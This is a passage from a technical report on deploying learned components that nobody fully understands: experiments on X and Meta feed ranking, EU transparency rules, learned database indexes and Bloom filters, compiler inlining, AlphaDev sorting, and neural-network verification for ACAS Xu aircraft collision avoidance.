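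Tests like these can help engineers decide what to change without a theory of how the ranker works. In 2017 Google reduced the click data used by Navboost from 18 months to 13, saw no meaningful change in quality, and kept the shorter period.

Some effects of a ranking take months to appear, so companies use holdbacks, in which a random group of users stays on the old version. When Twitter introduced a ranked feed in 2016, it kept 1% of its users on a chronological feed. Five years later, a team led by Ferenc Huszár, which included Twitter researchers, compared that group with users of the ranked feed in seven countries. In six of them, ranking increased the reach of politicians on the mainstream right more than that of politicians on the left. The comparison did not show why, although the researchers had access to the system. X's 2026 code can also withhold a fixed, random share of posts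 from particular users for experiments, though *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives the default share as zero.

### Three experiments on feeds

The largest published experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, studied 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users who agreed to take part. For three months, a randomly chosen group saw posts in chronological order instead of the usual ranking. They spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy material, though less uncivil language on Facebook. The researchers found no significant change in polarisation or political knowledge.

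That result is weaker evidence about Meta's normal ranking than it appears. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures during the experiment that reduced misinformation in the ranked feed. The comparison group was therefore using an unusual version of the ranking. Three months may also be too short for a change in feed to alter opinions that people formed over years.

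An experiment on X in 2023, published by Germain Gauthier and colleagues in *Nature* in 2026, reached a different result by testing switches in both directions. They randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active US users to the ranked feed or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more and shifted towards conservative positions on several questions, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. People who moved the other way showed no comparable shift. Neither switch significantly increased hostility towards the opposing party or changed people's party affiliation.

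The researchers traced the imbalance to the accounts people followed. The ranked feed led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following them after the ranking was turned off. If an operator falls back to a time-ordered feed, the network stops making new decisions, but the list of accounts it helped to build still determines what the user sees.

Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues changed one factor in X's feed ranking without the company's help. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds for ten days. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic acts, and the extension moved them down for some volunteers and up for others. Seeing fewer of these posts made people about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and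 seeing more made them about two points colder. The team estimated that a change of this size normally takes about three years in the US.

Piccardi's design comes closest to identifying a mechanism because it shows that the position of hostile posts affects users' feelings, at least over ten days and among people willing to install an extension. It doesn't show why X's network placed those posts where it did. Both experiments on X tested networks that xAI has since replaced, so their estimates may not hold for Phoenix.

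### What the EU requires

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to set out in plain language the "main parameters" of any system that recommends content. The explanation must cover at least the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have to change those parameters.

Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X and Google Search, have further duties. Each year they must assess serious risks from their services, such as effects on elections, fundamental rights and mental health, and consider how their ranking contributes. They must reduce the risks they find, pay for an independent audit at least once a year, and offer a ranking that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Regulators can require them to explain the design, logic and testing of their algorithms.

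It is debatable whether anyone can state the main parameters of a system like Phoenix, but there is a straightforward case that X can. People chose the list of predicted actions and the multipliers, and changing a multiplier alters the feed in a known direction. X could truthfully tell users that it favours posts they are likely to reply to or share, and penalises posts they are likely to report. Article 27 requires criteria and reasons, not an account of every weight, and few users would benefit from such an account.

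The argument against such a list is that it leaves out the predictions, which determine the order of posts because every post faces the same multipliers. X may be unable to say which parts of a user's history produced those predictions, and "We thought you would reply" explains little about why somebody saw a particular post. The criteria also can't be ranked by importance from their multipliers. In the worked example, the multiplier for a reply is ten times the one for a like, but replies contribute only twice as much, and reports have by far the largest multiplier and the smallest effect.

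A company could measure the relative importance of each ranking criterion without explaining how the network works. It could remove one prediction at a time, record how much real feeds change, and publish the method and results so that an auditor could repeat the measurements. These measurements would not explain why an individual user saw a particular post, and the company would have to repeat them after each retraining.

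Companies also worry that detailed disclosure would help people manipulate rankings. A 2019 EU regulation that set a similar duty for search engines let them withhold information that would enable such manipulation to harm consumers. Kim's interview suggests that general descriptions carry little of this risk. He said an earlier leak had named parts of Google's ranking system, but nobody could reconstruct the system without the curves and thresholds. For the same reason, a general description gives regulators little to test.

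The risk assessment may matter more than the list of parameters, because it concerns how a ranking affects people and can draw on experiments like Gauthier's. In January 2026 the European Commission extended its investigation of X to cover whether the company had properly assessed and reduced the risks of its recommendation systems, including the switch to one based on Grok.

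## Database indexes, compiler choices and sorting code with built-in checks

Unlike a search ranking, a database lookup has a single correct answer. If a bank's software looks up account 48213, a program can check almost instantly whether the returned record has that number. A learned component can therefore help with the lookup even if nobody can explain its weights. Other learned components only choose among options that all give the right result, so a bad choice wastes only time or space.

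### Learned indexes

Databases often keep records sorted by a key, such as an account number or a time, and use an index to find a given record. The standard index is a B-Tree, which narrows the search in stages. If each page of the tree holds 100 keys, the first page reduces 100 million candidates to one million, the second reduces those to 10,000, and so on.

Kraska, Beutel and colleagues (2017), in *The Case for Learned Index Structures*, proposed replacing the tree with a model that predicts where the record is. If the keys are a million consecutive numbers starting at 1,000,000, the prediction is easy, because subtracting 1,000,000 from the key gives the position. Real keys are less regular, so the model learns how they are distributed:

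position ≈ *F*(key) × *N*

where *N* is the number of records and *F*(key) is the estimated share of keys that are no larger than this one.

The prediction is usually a little off. After training, the developers run the model on every stored key and save its worst error in each direction. If those errors are 40 positions too early and 25 too late, a prediction of 5,000 means the record must lie between 4,975 and 5,040. A binary search, which halves the range at each step, finds the record in at most seven steps. Searching 200 million records the same way could take 28 steps.

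This guarantee is possible because the stored keys are a finite list and the developers can test every one. Yip and colleagues would not count such an exhaustive test as understanding the model, but the database only needs to find the record. The guarantee doesn't cover keys missing from the database, which matter when someone requests, say, every entry after three o'clock. If a search for such a key ends at the edge of the allowed range, the program widens the range and continues.

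The team's first network, with two layers of 32 units, was far too slow. It took about 80,000 nanoseconds per prediction, against 300 for a B-Tree, partly because the software running it was built for much larger networks. A single network was also poor at narrowing thousands of candidates to hundreds, though it learned the overall distribution well. Kraska and colleagues therefore used a small model to choose among thousands of simpler ones, mostly straight lines, each covering part of the keys. In a hybrid version, a B-Tree replaces any simpler model whose worst error exceeds a set limit. If the data were extremely hard to model, the whole index would in effect become a B-Tree.

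| Keys | B-Tree lookup (nanoseconds) | Learned lookup (nanoseconds) | B-Tree size (MB) | Learned size (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longitudes of places on a map | 265 | 82 | 13.11 | 1.53 |
| Times of requests to a university website | 260 | 144 | 12.98 | 1.53 |
| Artificial, very uneven numbers | 263 | 152 | 12.46 | 1.53 |
| Document names from a Google product | 1,288 | 1,605 | 3.28 | 1.22 |

The learned index was slower on the document names, which are text. Replacing its least accurate models with B-Trees brought the time down to 1,220 nanoseconds. Without any B-Trees, a search that checked three positions around the prediction reduced it to 1,155 nanoseconds.

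All these tests used data that sat in memory and never changed. *Benchmarking Learned Indexes* (Marcus, Kipf and colleagues, 2020) found that, under the same conditions, learned indexes could also beat well-tuned conventional ones on four real datasets.

### The Bigtable trial

Bigtable, one of Google's largest databases, stores records on disk in blocks and reads a whole block at a time. A slightly wrong prediction of a record's location could require fetching a second block, which takes far longer than checking a few nearby positions in memory. In *Learned Indexes for a Google-scale Disk-based Database*, Abu-Libdeh, Altınbüken and colleagues (2020) avoided wrong predictions by using the model to place each record.

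When Bigtable writes a file, the model estimates how many bytes of data come before each key. The program divides this estimate by the desired block size and rounds down to get the block number. With blocks of 32,000 bytes, an estimate of 100,000 gives 3.125, so the record goes into block 3. A later lookup of that key repeats the calculation and reads block 3. Poor estimates make some blocks larger than others, but each record is always in its predicted block. The model's estimates never fall as the keys increase, so the records also stay in order.

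The team tested this on five servers, using a table of 256 million rows. With the learned index, the average time to fetch one row was 36% lower than with Bigtable's usual index, and the servers handled 55% more of these requests. For scans of 100 consecutive rows, the time fell by 22% and throughput rose by 28%. The gain came from the learned index's small size, which meant the servers didn't have to fetch parts of it from disk. Its faster calculation hardly mattered, because it saves nanoseconds and Bigtable requests take milliseconds.

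The keys in this test were random integers, which are probably among the easiest for a simple model to fit, although Abu-Libdeh and colleagues reported similar early results with other kinds of data. Their model was just a straight line, fitted after a fixed rule had turned each text key into a number. Engineers can fully understand such a model, so the trial is evidence for learned indexes but provides little evidence about deploying a network nobody understands.

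It is uncertain whether Google used the learned index after the trial. Suttle and Dinnyes (2025), in *Improving Bigtable single-row read throughput by 70%*, credit that later gain to better caching, simpler handling of single-row requests and better scheduling, and do not mention learned indexes. Adoption elsewhere also appears to be slow. *A Pragmatic Approach to Learned Indexing in RocksDB* (2026; abstract on the website of Mila, a Quebec AI institute) describes production use as limited. One reason it gives is that no learned index yet matches a B-Tree variant at handling many simultaneous users and at keeping data safely on disk.

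### Learned Bloom filters

Before reading a file from disk, Bigtable uses a Bloom filter to check whether the file could contain the key. The filter is a row of bits that all start at zero. To add a key, Bigtable runs it through several hash functions, each of which picks a position that looks random, and sets the bits at those positions to one. To look up a key, it checks the same positions. If any bit is zero, the key is not in the file. If all are one, it probably is, but other keys may have set those bits. With half the bits set and seven hash functions, the chance of such a false positive is (1/2)⁷, or about 0.8%.

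Kraska and colleagues put a model in front of the filter. The model scores each item, and the program answers "yes" if the score reaches a threshold. Otherwise, the program checks a smaller backup filter, which contains every stored item that scored below the threshold. A stored item therefore gets a "yes" from either the model or the backup filter, however bad the model is.

An item that isn't stored gets a wrong "yes" if the model makes a mistake, or if the model is right and the backup filter makes a mistake. The overall false-positive rate is

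*F* = *F*ₘ + (1 − *F*ₘ)*F*_b

where *F*ₘ is the model's rate and *F*_b is the backup filter's. For a target of 1%, Kraska and colleagues allowed 0.5% for each, which gives 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.005 = 0.009975, or 0.9975%.

For a list of 1.7 million phishing addresses, an ordinary filter with a 1% false-positive rate needed 2.04 megabytes. The learned version needed 1.31 megabytes, 36% less, even though its network missed 55% of the addresses and a backup filter had to catch them. At a target rate of 0.1%, the network missed 76% and the learned version was only 15% smaller than the ordinary filter.

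Mitzenmacher (2019), in *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters, and Optimizing by Sandwiching*, points out that a false-positive rate measured for a learned filter holds only if later queries resemble the test queries. An ordinary Bloom filter has nearly the same rate for any set of queries, provided nobody chose them with knowledge of its hash functions.

Mitzenmacher's example stores 1,000 numbers below one million. Half of them lie between 1,000 and 2,000, and the model returns "yes" for everything in that range. If people query only numbers below 100,000, a much larger share of their queries falls in the range. Mitzenmacher says the false positive rate rises from 0.04% to 0.22%. These figures look too low, because about 500 numbers in the range are not stored. Counting them gives a rise from about 0.07% to 0.52%, which makes the problem slightly worse.

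In security, queries may well resemble the stored items, since a legitimate bank's login page looks much like a fake one. The consequences of a false positive also depend on the use. In a database, it causes one unnecessary disk read, but in a browser it could block a legitimate site unless the browser checks the full list before showing a warning.

Mitzenmacher's remedy is to put another ordinary filter in front of the model. If this filter stops 90% of the items that are not stored, it cuts the overall false-positive rate to a tenth, whichever part of the range people query, though the model can still make the rate vary from one part to another. *Optimizing Learned Bloom Filters by Sandwiching* (2018) had already suggested that this arrangement would make learned filters more robust when queries change.

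### Inlining in the LLVM compiler

A compiler translates a programmer's code into processor instructions. It makes many choices that affect the program's size and speed but not its results. One is whether to inline a function call, which means replacing the call with a copy of the function's code. Inlining can make a program larger, because it duplicates code, or smaller, because the compiler can then simplify the copy or delete the original. Each choice also affects later ones, so finding the best combination could take far too long.

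LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, decided which function calls to inline using rules that engineers had tuned for years. *MLGO* (Trofin, Lin and colleagues, 2021) replaced those rules with a small neural network. The network receives 11 numbers about each call, such as how many blocks of code the function contains and how many of its inputs are constants, and outputs "inline" or "don't inline". The hand-written code that carries out the inlining is unchanged, and it also handles the cases where correctness or the programmer's instructions determine the choice.

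The team accepted that it would not be able to understand the network's choices. Hand-written rules become harder to maintain as engineers add measurements, whereas training can combine many measurements automatically. Nobody could supply examples of perfect choices, so the team used reinforcement learning, with the size of the compiled code as the score. It first trained the network to imitate LLVM's rules.

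Trofin and colleagues trained the network on more than 28,000 pieces of a Google search application. It reduced the size of that application's code by 4.95% compared with LLVM's setting for minimizing program size. They also trained a deeper network by making random changes to its weights and adjusting the weights toward the changes that worked. This network reduced the size by 5.94%, but training took about 150 hours instead of 12 and used nearly five times as many machines or processes to collect data. The largest reduction was 7%. The networks also reduced the size of other programs, including Clang, LLVM's own compiler for C and C++.

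Training stops before the compiler ships, so the same code always produces the same program. The network adds about 1% to compilation time and 115 kilobytes to the compiler. A developer can easily check the reduction in program size by compiling with and without the network, and can keep the smaller result.

The guarantee that a program keeps its meaning depends on the hand-written inlining code, and an unusual series of choices by the network could expose a bug in that code. In 2021, LLVM still used the old rules unless a developer switched the network on.

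### Decoding a file before sending it

Lossless compression has to restore every bit of the original. In a learned lossless codec, a network supplies the probabilities for entropy coding, and the sender can check the result in three steps:

1. It compresses the file.
2. It decodes the compressed file and compares every bit with the original.
3. If they match, it sends the compressed file. If not, it uses an ordinary method, such as the one in ZIP files, and marks the file accordingly.

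Decompressing a file and comparing the result with the original shows whether the codec worked on that file, so the sender doesn't have to assume that the file resembles the test files. The check takes extra time, and it can roughly double the work when the decoder has to run the same network for every value. A codec like PICO can't use it, because a restored photograph never matches the original exactly.

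The check also covers only the device that performed it. The file may still fail to decode on a receiver's chip that rounds differently, as happened with several learned image and video codecs. The sender can include a checksum, a short number calculated from the original, for the receiver to compare with one calculated from the decoded file. A 32-bit checksum would miss random damage about once in four billion cases. But a checksum only detects the failure, so the sender has to keep the original until the receiver confirms that decoding worked. An archive that deletes its originals would have nothing to resend if a new computer failed to decode a file ten years later.

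### Sorting routines found by AlphaDev

AlphaDev is a learned system that writes sorting code, and users run only the code. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, trained it to treat writing a sorting routine as a single-player game. The routines it found for sorting three, four and five items went into LLVM's standard C++ library, which a great many applications use. Longer sorts can use such short routines as building blocks.

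Google DeepMind (2023) announced sorting improvements of up to 70% for short sequences and about 1.7% for sequences of more than 250,000 items. *AI Builds Better Sorting Algorithms* reports that sorting took 64% less time for four whole numbers and 71% less for five, but only about 10% less for 16.

The shipped code consists of a few processor instructions that people can read, with no neural network. Five days after the paper appeared, Justine (2023) discussed the routines in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm* from the perspective of a C library maintainer looking for good code to include.

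Engineers can also test such a routine completely if it only compares and moves numbers, because its behaviour then depends only on their relative order. Five numbers can come in 541 orders, counting ties, so 541 tests cover every possible input.

A proof can do the same for algorithms with too many inputs to test. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes OpenAI's proof that the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, takes about *n*√(log *n*) arithmetic steps for *n* samples. Others can use the machine-checked version to confirm the result without knowing how OpenAI found it. The proof does not make real programs faster, since the step count excludes the time a computer spends moving data.

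### Slow cases, hostile inputs and changing data

A learned index can find the correct record but take too long to do it. One record whose position the model predicts badly widens the search range for every key that model handles. If the worst error grew to 50,000 positions in each direction, a binary search could take 17 steps instead of seven. The extra steps are tolerable in memory, but on disk each one might require another read. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *HIRE* that learned indexes often have long delays on their slowest requests and perform unevenly across different workloads, which has limited their use in production. Their design combines learned models with conventional index structures.

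If the MLGO network inlined far too much, the program would still be correct, but later stages of compilation might take a very long time. Trofin and colleagues therefore set a hard limit on how much the number of instructions can grow.

An attacker may also cause slow cases on purpose. Mitzenmacher warns that anyone with access to a finished Bloom filter, even an ordinary one, can find items that produce false positives. Many such queries would make a database read its disks needlessly. Someone who can add records to a learned index might likewise choose ones whose positions its model predicts badly. Measuring average speed on ordinary traffic does not protect against either attack.

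Changes to the data can cause wrong answers as well as slow ones. If a database inserts 50 records at the start of a sorted table, every existing record moves 50 places. An index that still relied on the old limits of 40 and 25 positions could miss a record that is in the table. The database must update the limits or use a search that keeps widening until it finds the right place. Bigtable avoids the problem because its files never change once written, and each new file gets its own model.

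A learned Bloom filter can add new items to its backup filter, but this raises the false-positive rate faster than adding them to an ordinary filter would, because the backup is smaller. Deleted items remain as false positives. Retraining the model solves both problems, but only if the operator has kept the full list of stored items, which an ordinary filter may not require.

The MLGO network still reduced the size of the same programs after programmers had worked on them for months. When it does badly on new code, Trofin and colleagues suggest adding that code to the training data and, if this fails, looking for a measurement the network lacks. If a release can't wait, engineers can switch the affected part of the program back to the hand-written rules.

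## Neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

Collision avoidance is a more demanding use for a learned component than a database or a compiler, because an aircraft can't undo a bad turn the way a compiler can discard a bad result and try again. Researchers have spent almost a decade trying to prove how neural networks would behave in this role.

Large airliners must carry a system called TCAS, which advises pilots how to avoid a nearby aircraft. ACAS X is a newer family of such systems, and ACAS Xu is its version for unmanned aircraft. For horizontal manoeuvres, ACAS Xu chooses among five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means no turn is needed. The other four are weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right turns, where a weak turn is 1.5 degrees a second and a strong turn is 3.

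### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu looks up its advice in a table that a program computed in advance. The program used a mathematical model of encounters between aircraft to score each advisory, weighing the risk of collision against needless alerts. Each situation in the table is defined by seven values: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

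The original table of scores took up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers made it 180 times smaller by removing situations where the scores varied smoothly. This left 120 million situations with five scores each, which take up 2.4 gigabytes at four bytes a score. That is still too large for older aircraft computers, where the limit is about 120 megabytes, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

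In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained neural networks to reproduce the scores. The version that later researchers studied has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network takes the other five facts as inputs, passes them through six layers of 50 units, and outputs a score for each of the five possible advisories. The advisory with the lowest score is the best.

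| Part of one network | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to first layer | 5 × 50 + 50 | 300 |
| Five steps between layers | 5 × (50 × 50 + 50) | 12,750 |
| Last layer to outputs | 50 × 5 + 5 | 255 |
| Whole network | 300 + 12,750 + 255 | 13,305 |

At four bytes per weight, each network takes about 53 kilobytes, and all 45 together take 2.4 megabytes, a thousandth the size of the table.

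Two advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a small error can swap them. Julian and colleagues therefore changed the training objective to penalise an error more heavily if it made the best advisory look worse or another look better. With this change, the network matched the table's turn advisories 90–94% of the time, up from 72–74%. In simulated encounters, it did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency and slightly worse on one. Julian and colleagues attribute the better results to the network's smooth output, whereas the table has to use the nearest listed situation.

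A later comparison, *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026), was less favourable. It tested five of the 45 networks against the tables. The networks agreed with 92–99% of the "clear of conflict" entries but with only 57–70% of the entries that called for a turn. The comparison used five tables of about 90 million situations each, so the networks had learned from a different table, which may explain some of the disagreement.

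The operational system uses tables, which Boniol and colleagues describe as certified and as the exact logic used in operation. The neural networks remained a research prototype.

### How Reluplex searches for a counterexample

Engineers can check a table one entry at a time, but a network also gives advice for every distance and angle between the entries, so no list of tests can cover every input. Developers had tested earlier collision avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) considered such testing insufficient for networks and built a program that can prove properties for whole ranges of inputs.

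To prove a property, Reluplex searches for an input that breaks it. If it finds one, engineers have a counterexample they can run. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for every input in the range.

The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Each one is either active, passing on a positive input, or inactive, with an output of zero. If the state of every unit were known, the network would reduce to linear equations, and a standard algorithm called simplex could quickly determine whether any input satisfied them. But each unit whose state is unknown doubles the number of cases, so 300 units give 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

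Reluplex delays these splits. It stores each ReLU's input and output separately and temporarily allows them to be inconsistent. It then repairs the inconsistencies one by one, and splits on a unit only after repairing it five times.

A network with two units, adapted from an example by Katz and colleagues, is small enough to work through by hand. Its input is *x*. Unit A receives *x*, unit B receives −*x*, and the output *y* is the sum of what the two units pass on:

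*y* = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*)

Suppose an engineer asks whether any *x* between 0 and 1 gives a *y* of at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every number at zero and repairs whatever is wrong:

1. The output is too small, so it raises *y* to 0.5.
2. The two units must add up to *y*, so it sets the number leaving A to 0.5.
3. A now passes on 0.5 but receives 0, so it raises the number entering A to 0.5.
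4. A receives *x*, so *x* must be 0.5, and B must receive −0.5.
5. B receives a negative number and passes on 0, which is correct. Everything now agrees, and *x* = 0.5 is an answer.

The search needed no splits. Now suppose the engineer wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1 when *x* is between −1 and 1. Each unit can pass on anything from 0 to 1, so considering them separately shows only that *y* is at most 2. The solver has to split on unit A:

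- If A is active, *x* is zero or more. B then receives zero or less and must pass on 0, so *y* equals *x*, which is at most 1.
- If A is inactive, *x* is zero or less. A passes on 0 and B passes on −*x*, so *y* is again at most 1.

Neither case allows *y* above 1, which proves the property. One split was enough for both units because fixing A's state also fixed B's. In larger networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the units also fixed the states of all the rest.

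### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on a single network and some on many.

| Property | Networks | Proved | Broken | Unfinished | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 |
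| 3. If the other aircraft is close and head-on, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 7.8 |
| 4. If it is close ahead and flying the same way more slowly, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 5. If it is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 6. If it is far enough away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
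| 7. If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8. If vertical separation is large and the last advice was a weak left turn, the advice is that turn again or "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| 9. A nearby aircraft changes the advice from a weak right turn to a strong left one | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| 10. If the other aircraft is very far away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |
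| Total | 171 | 130 | 36 | 5 | 244 |

The finished checks alone took about ten days of computing, and they were far beyond the general-purpose solvers of the time. On eight easier problems with a limit of four hours each, Reluplex solved them all in at most 93 seconds each, while the best of five rival solvers solved three.

In its exact form, property 3 applies when the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and flying almost directly towards the drone. The drone must be flying at 980 feet a second or more and the other aircraft at 960 or more. The proof covers every combination of values within these limits, including values that no table entry or simulation used.

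Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 were for property 2. Katz and colleagues investigated these and judged the behaviour acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory and may do so even when the other aircraft is far away. The remaining counterexample, for property 8, showed a real discrepancy between the network and the table. Simulations had already revealed the same problem, and the team planned to retrain the network.

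### Verification tools in 2026

Researchers now compare verification tools in an annual competition, which still includes the ACAS Xu networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the 13 tools completed all 186 ACAS Xu checks within the limit of 116 seconds each. These three tools proved the property in 139 checks and found a counterexample in 47. The checks include the five that Reluplex could not finish and property 6, which had taken Reluplex 50 hours.

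The leading tools mostly calculate upper and lower limits for every unit, as in the two-unit example, and split the problem into cases when the limits are too loose. Graphics chips let them process many of these cases at once. The winner, α,β-CROWN, scored 2,344 out of 2,400 points in the main track. Vibecheck came second with 2,279. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

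ACAS Xu is now an easy test for the best tools, but its networks are small. The competition's largest network has 138 million weights, about 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. Networks can also be hard to check for reasons other than size. The best tool completed 63% of 60 checks of image classifiers that the organisers chose partly because they had proved hard.

The tools also make mistakes. In the main track, α,β-CROWN gave one wrong or unsupported answer, NeuralSAT gave 94, and an early tool called Agate gave 955, partly because of a bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. The organisers often don't know the right answer in advance, so they can detect and penalise a false claim of proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample.

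SobolBox samples a network's outputs and may report that a property holds if it finds no violation, although its developer acknowledges that this proves nothing. It reported that 115 properties of the ACAS Xu networks held and received no penalty. On another set of networks, other tools showed that two of its claims were wrong. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every tool to supply a proof that a separate program can check. Such proofs would make an assurance case much stronger, because the regulator would have to trust only the checking program.

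### Rounding errors

Most of these proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, but a computer rounds them. A property proved for the exact network might therefore fail on the aircraft, much as learned codecs gave different results on different chips. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that this was a practical problem by finding images that a network misclassified even though a verification tool had proved that no such images existed.

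Reluplex rounds numbers as it searches, because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt the equations if it exceeded one part in a million. They acknowledged that this raised confidence in the results but did not guarantee that they were correct.

The 2026 competition tightened its rules for such cases. Organisers run each counterexample through a fixed version of standard software. One that breaks the property exactly counts as valid and overrides any claimed proof. If one breaks the property only with an allowed output error of 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the result does not count against other tools. Ladner and colleagues say this makes the verdicts repeatable, but a very close case could still come out differently on another machine.

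One solution is a tool that allows for rounding in its own calculations, as PyRAT, which came third, does when it runs on an ordinary processor. Engineers can also prove a property with some margin. Suppose a proof shows that the score for "clear of conflict" is always at least 0.01 above the best score, and a separate calculation shows that rounding cannot change any score by more than 0.001. Rounding on the aircraft's computer then can't reverse the order of the two scores. This works only where the network has a margin, and the margin between two advisories shrinks to zero where the advice changes from one to the other.

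### From one decision to a whole encounter

Property 3 covers a single decision, made when it is probably too late to avoid a collision. At the speeds it covers, the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet a second or more. If they are 1,800 feet apart at the same height, they will meet in less than a second, and even a strong turn would change the drone's heading by less than three degrees. It is useful to know that the network never classifies this situation as safe, but whether the aircraft collide depends on the earlier advice.

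Collision avoidance is a closed loop in which each advisory changes the positions the network receives next. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to show that following the networks' advice avoids collisions. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran tried to show this for the ACAS Xu networks by working backwards from collisions to the situations that could lead to them. Even assuming perfect sensors, a drone that obeyed instantly and another aircraft that flew straight, they found encounters in which following the networks' advice led to a collision.

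This result matters more than the 130 proofs from 2017 for deciding whether to use the networks. The result and the proofs can both be correct, because none of the ten properties requires a series of decisions to keep the aircraft apart. Bak and Tran analysed the prototype networks, so their result doesn't show that the operational tables are unsafe.

Closed-loop proofs are more practical for aircraft than for congestion controllers such as Sage, because an aircraft's motion is easier to model than packet timing. One method is to find a set of safe states and prove that a single step from any of them stays in the set. The same proof applies to every later step, so it covers a flight of any length. The 2026 competition included 12 checks of this kind on simple control tasks with two to six variables. Three tools completed all 12, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. But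 these proofs depend on the model of the vehicle, and a gust of wind that the model leaves out could push the aircraft outside the safe set.

### Who decides what to prove

A verification tool can check only the properties that people give it, and people can easily apply a sensible property to situations where it shouldn't hold. Katz and colleagues did not apply properties 3 and 4 to three of the networks. These networks cover situations in which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will keep their vertical separation for at least another minute. "Clear of conflict" could well be the right advice there, even if the aircraft look close on a map.

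The competition checks both properties on all 45 networks. It therefore runs 15 more checks than Katz and colleagues did, including nine for property 2, and produces 11 more counterexamples. Some of these counterexamples probably come from applying a property too widely rather than from a bad network.

Boniol and colleagues checked the ten properties against the tables and found that four failed for at least one previous advisory. They concluded that properties proved on networks can fail on the system the networks imitate, and asked whether the tables or the properties should define correct behaviour.

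The failures contradict the earlier proofs less than this suggests. Properties 1 and 2 concern scores, but Boniol and colleagues' method stores only the chosen advisory, so they must have checked something slightly different. Properties 5 and 7 failed only when the previous advisory was a turn. Katz and colleagues had checked them only when it was "clear of conflict", and in that case the tables satisfy both.

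Most learned components have no specification, but the ACAS Xu networks have a table of the intended advice for millions of situations. Engineers can still disagree about whether a particular entry is sensible. If an entry violates a property, the solver can only supply the example, and someone who understands flying has to decide whether to change the entry or the property.

### Keeping part of the table

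In 2021, Mathieu Damour and colleagues proposed a hybrid that uses the networks but keeps part of the table as a backup. Engineers identify in advance the regions where a network is unreliable and store the table entries for them. In flight, the system uses the stored entries in those regions and the network everywhere else. Because the engineers have already mapped where the network may fail, the system doesn't need to detect a failure as it happens, as most fallbacks do.

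Boniol and colleagues compare the memory needed for one previous advisory:

| Version | Megabytes | Advice compared with the table |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 944 | – |
| Nine networks | 0.5 | Often different where a turn is needed |
| Nine networks with a safety net | At least 65 | The table's own advice in the unreliable regions |
| Decision diagram | 1.8 to 2.8 | Identical for every entry |

The safety net takes up far more space than the networks. If each of the five previous advisories needed 65 megabytes, the total would be 325 megabytes. Julian and colleagues wanted 120, although their table was smaller than the ones in this comparison. If the networks were unreliable in many places, the system would have to keep most of the table and would save little space.

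The last row shows a method that Boniol and colleagues developed to compress the lookup table exactly, without a neural network. They turn each situation into a string of bits, and a binary decision diagram tests the bits one at a time until it reaches an advisory. The diagram is small because branches that continue identically share one copy. All five diagrams take about 12 megabytes, and the team checked the resulting program against every table entry. On an ordinary desktop computer, the diagram took 0.45 microseconds on average to produce an advisory, compared with 1.6 for the networks.

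This result supports Rudin's advice to look for an alternative before accepting a black box. The program has about 1.5 million lines, so it would be hard to read, but engineers can prove that it matches the table. Its main weakness is that it discards the scores, which ACAS Xu needs to choose one manoeuvre when several aircraft are nearby. Julian and colleagues also describe using the scores to allow for uncertain sensor readings. The diagrams can't yet replace the networks for every purpose, because the networks keep approximate scores.

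### What regulators ask for

Ordinary aviation software standards call for engineers to trace each requirement to the code that meets it. No single weight in a neural network corresponds to a requirement, so regulators and industry groups are developing other kinds of evidence.

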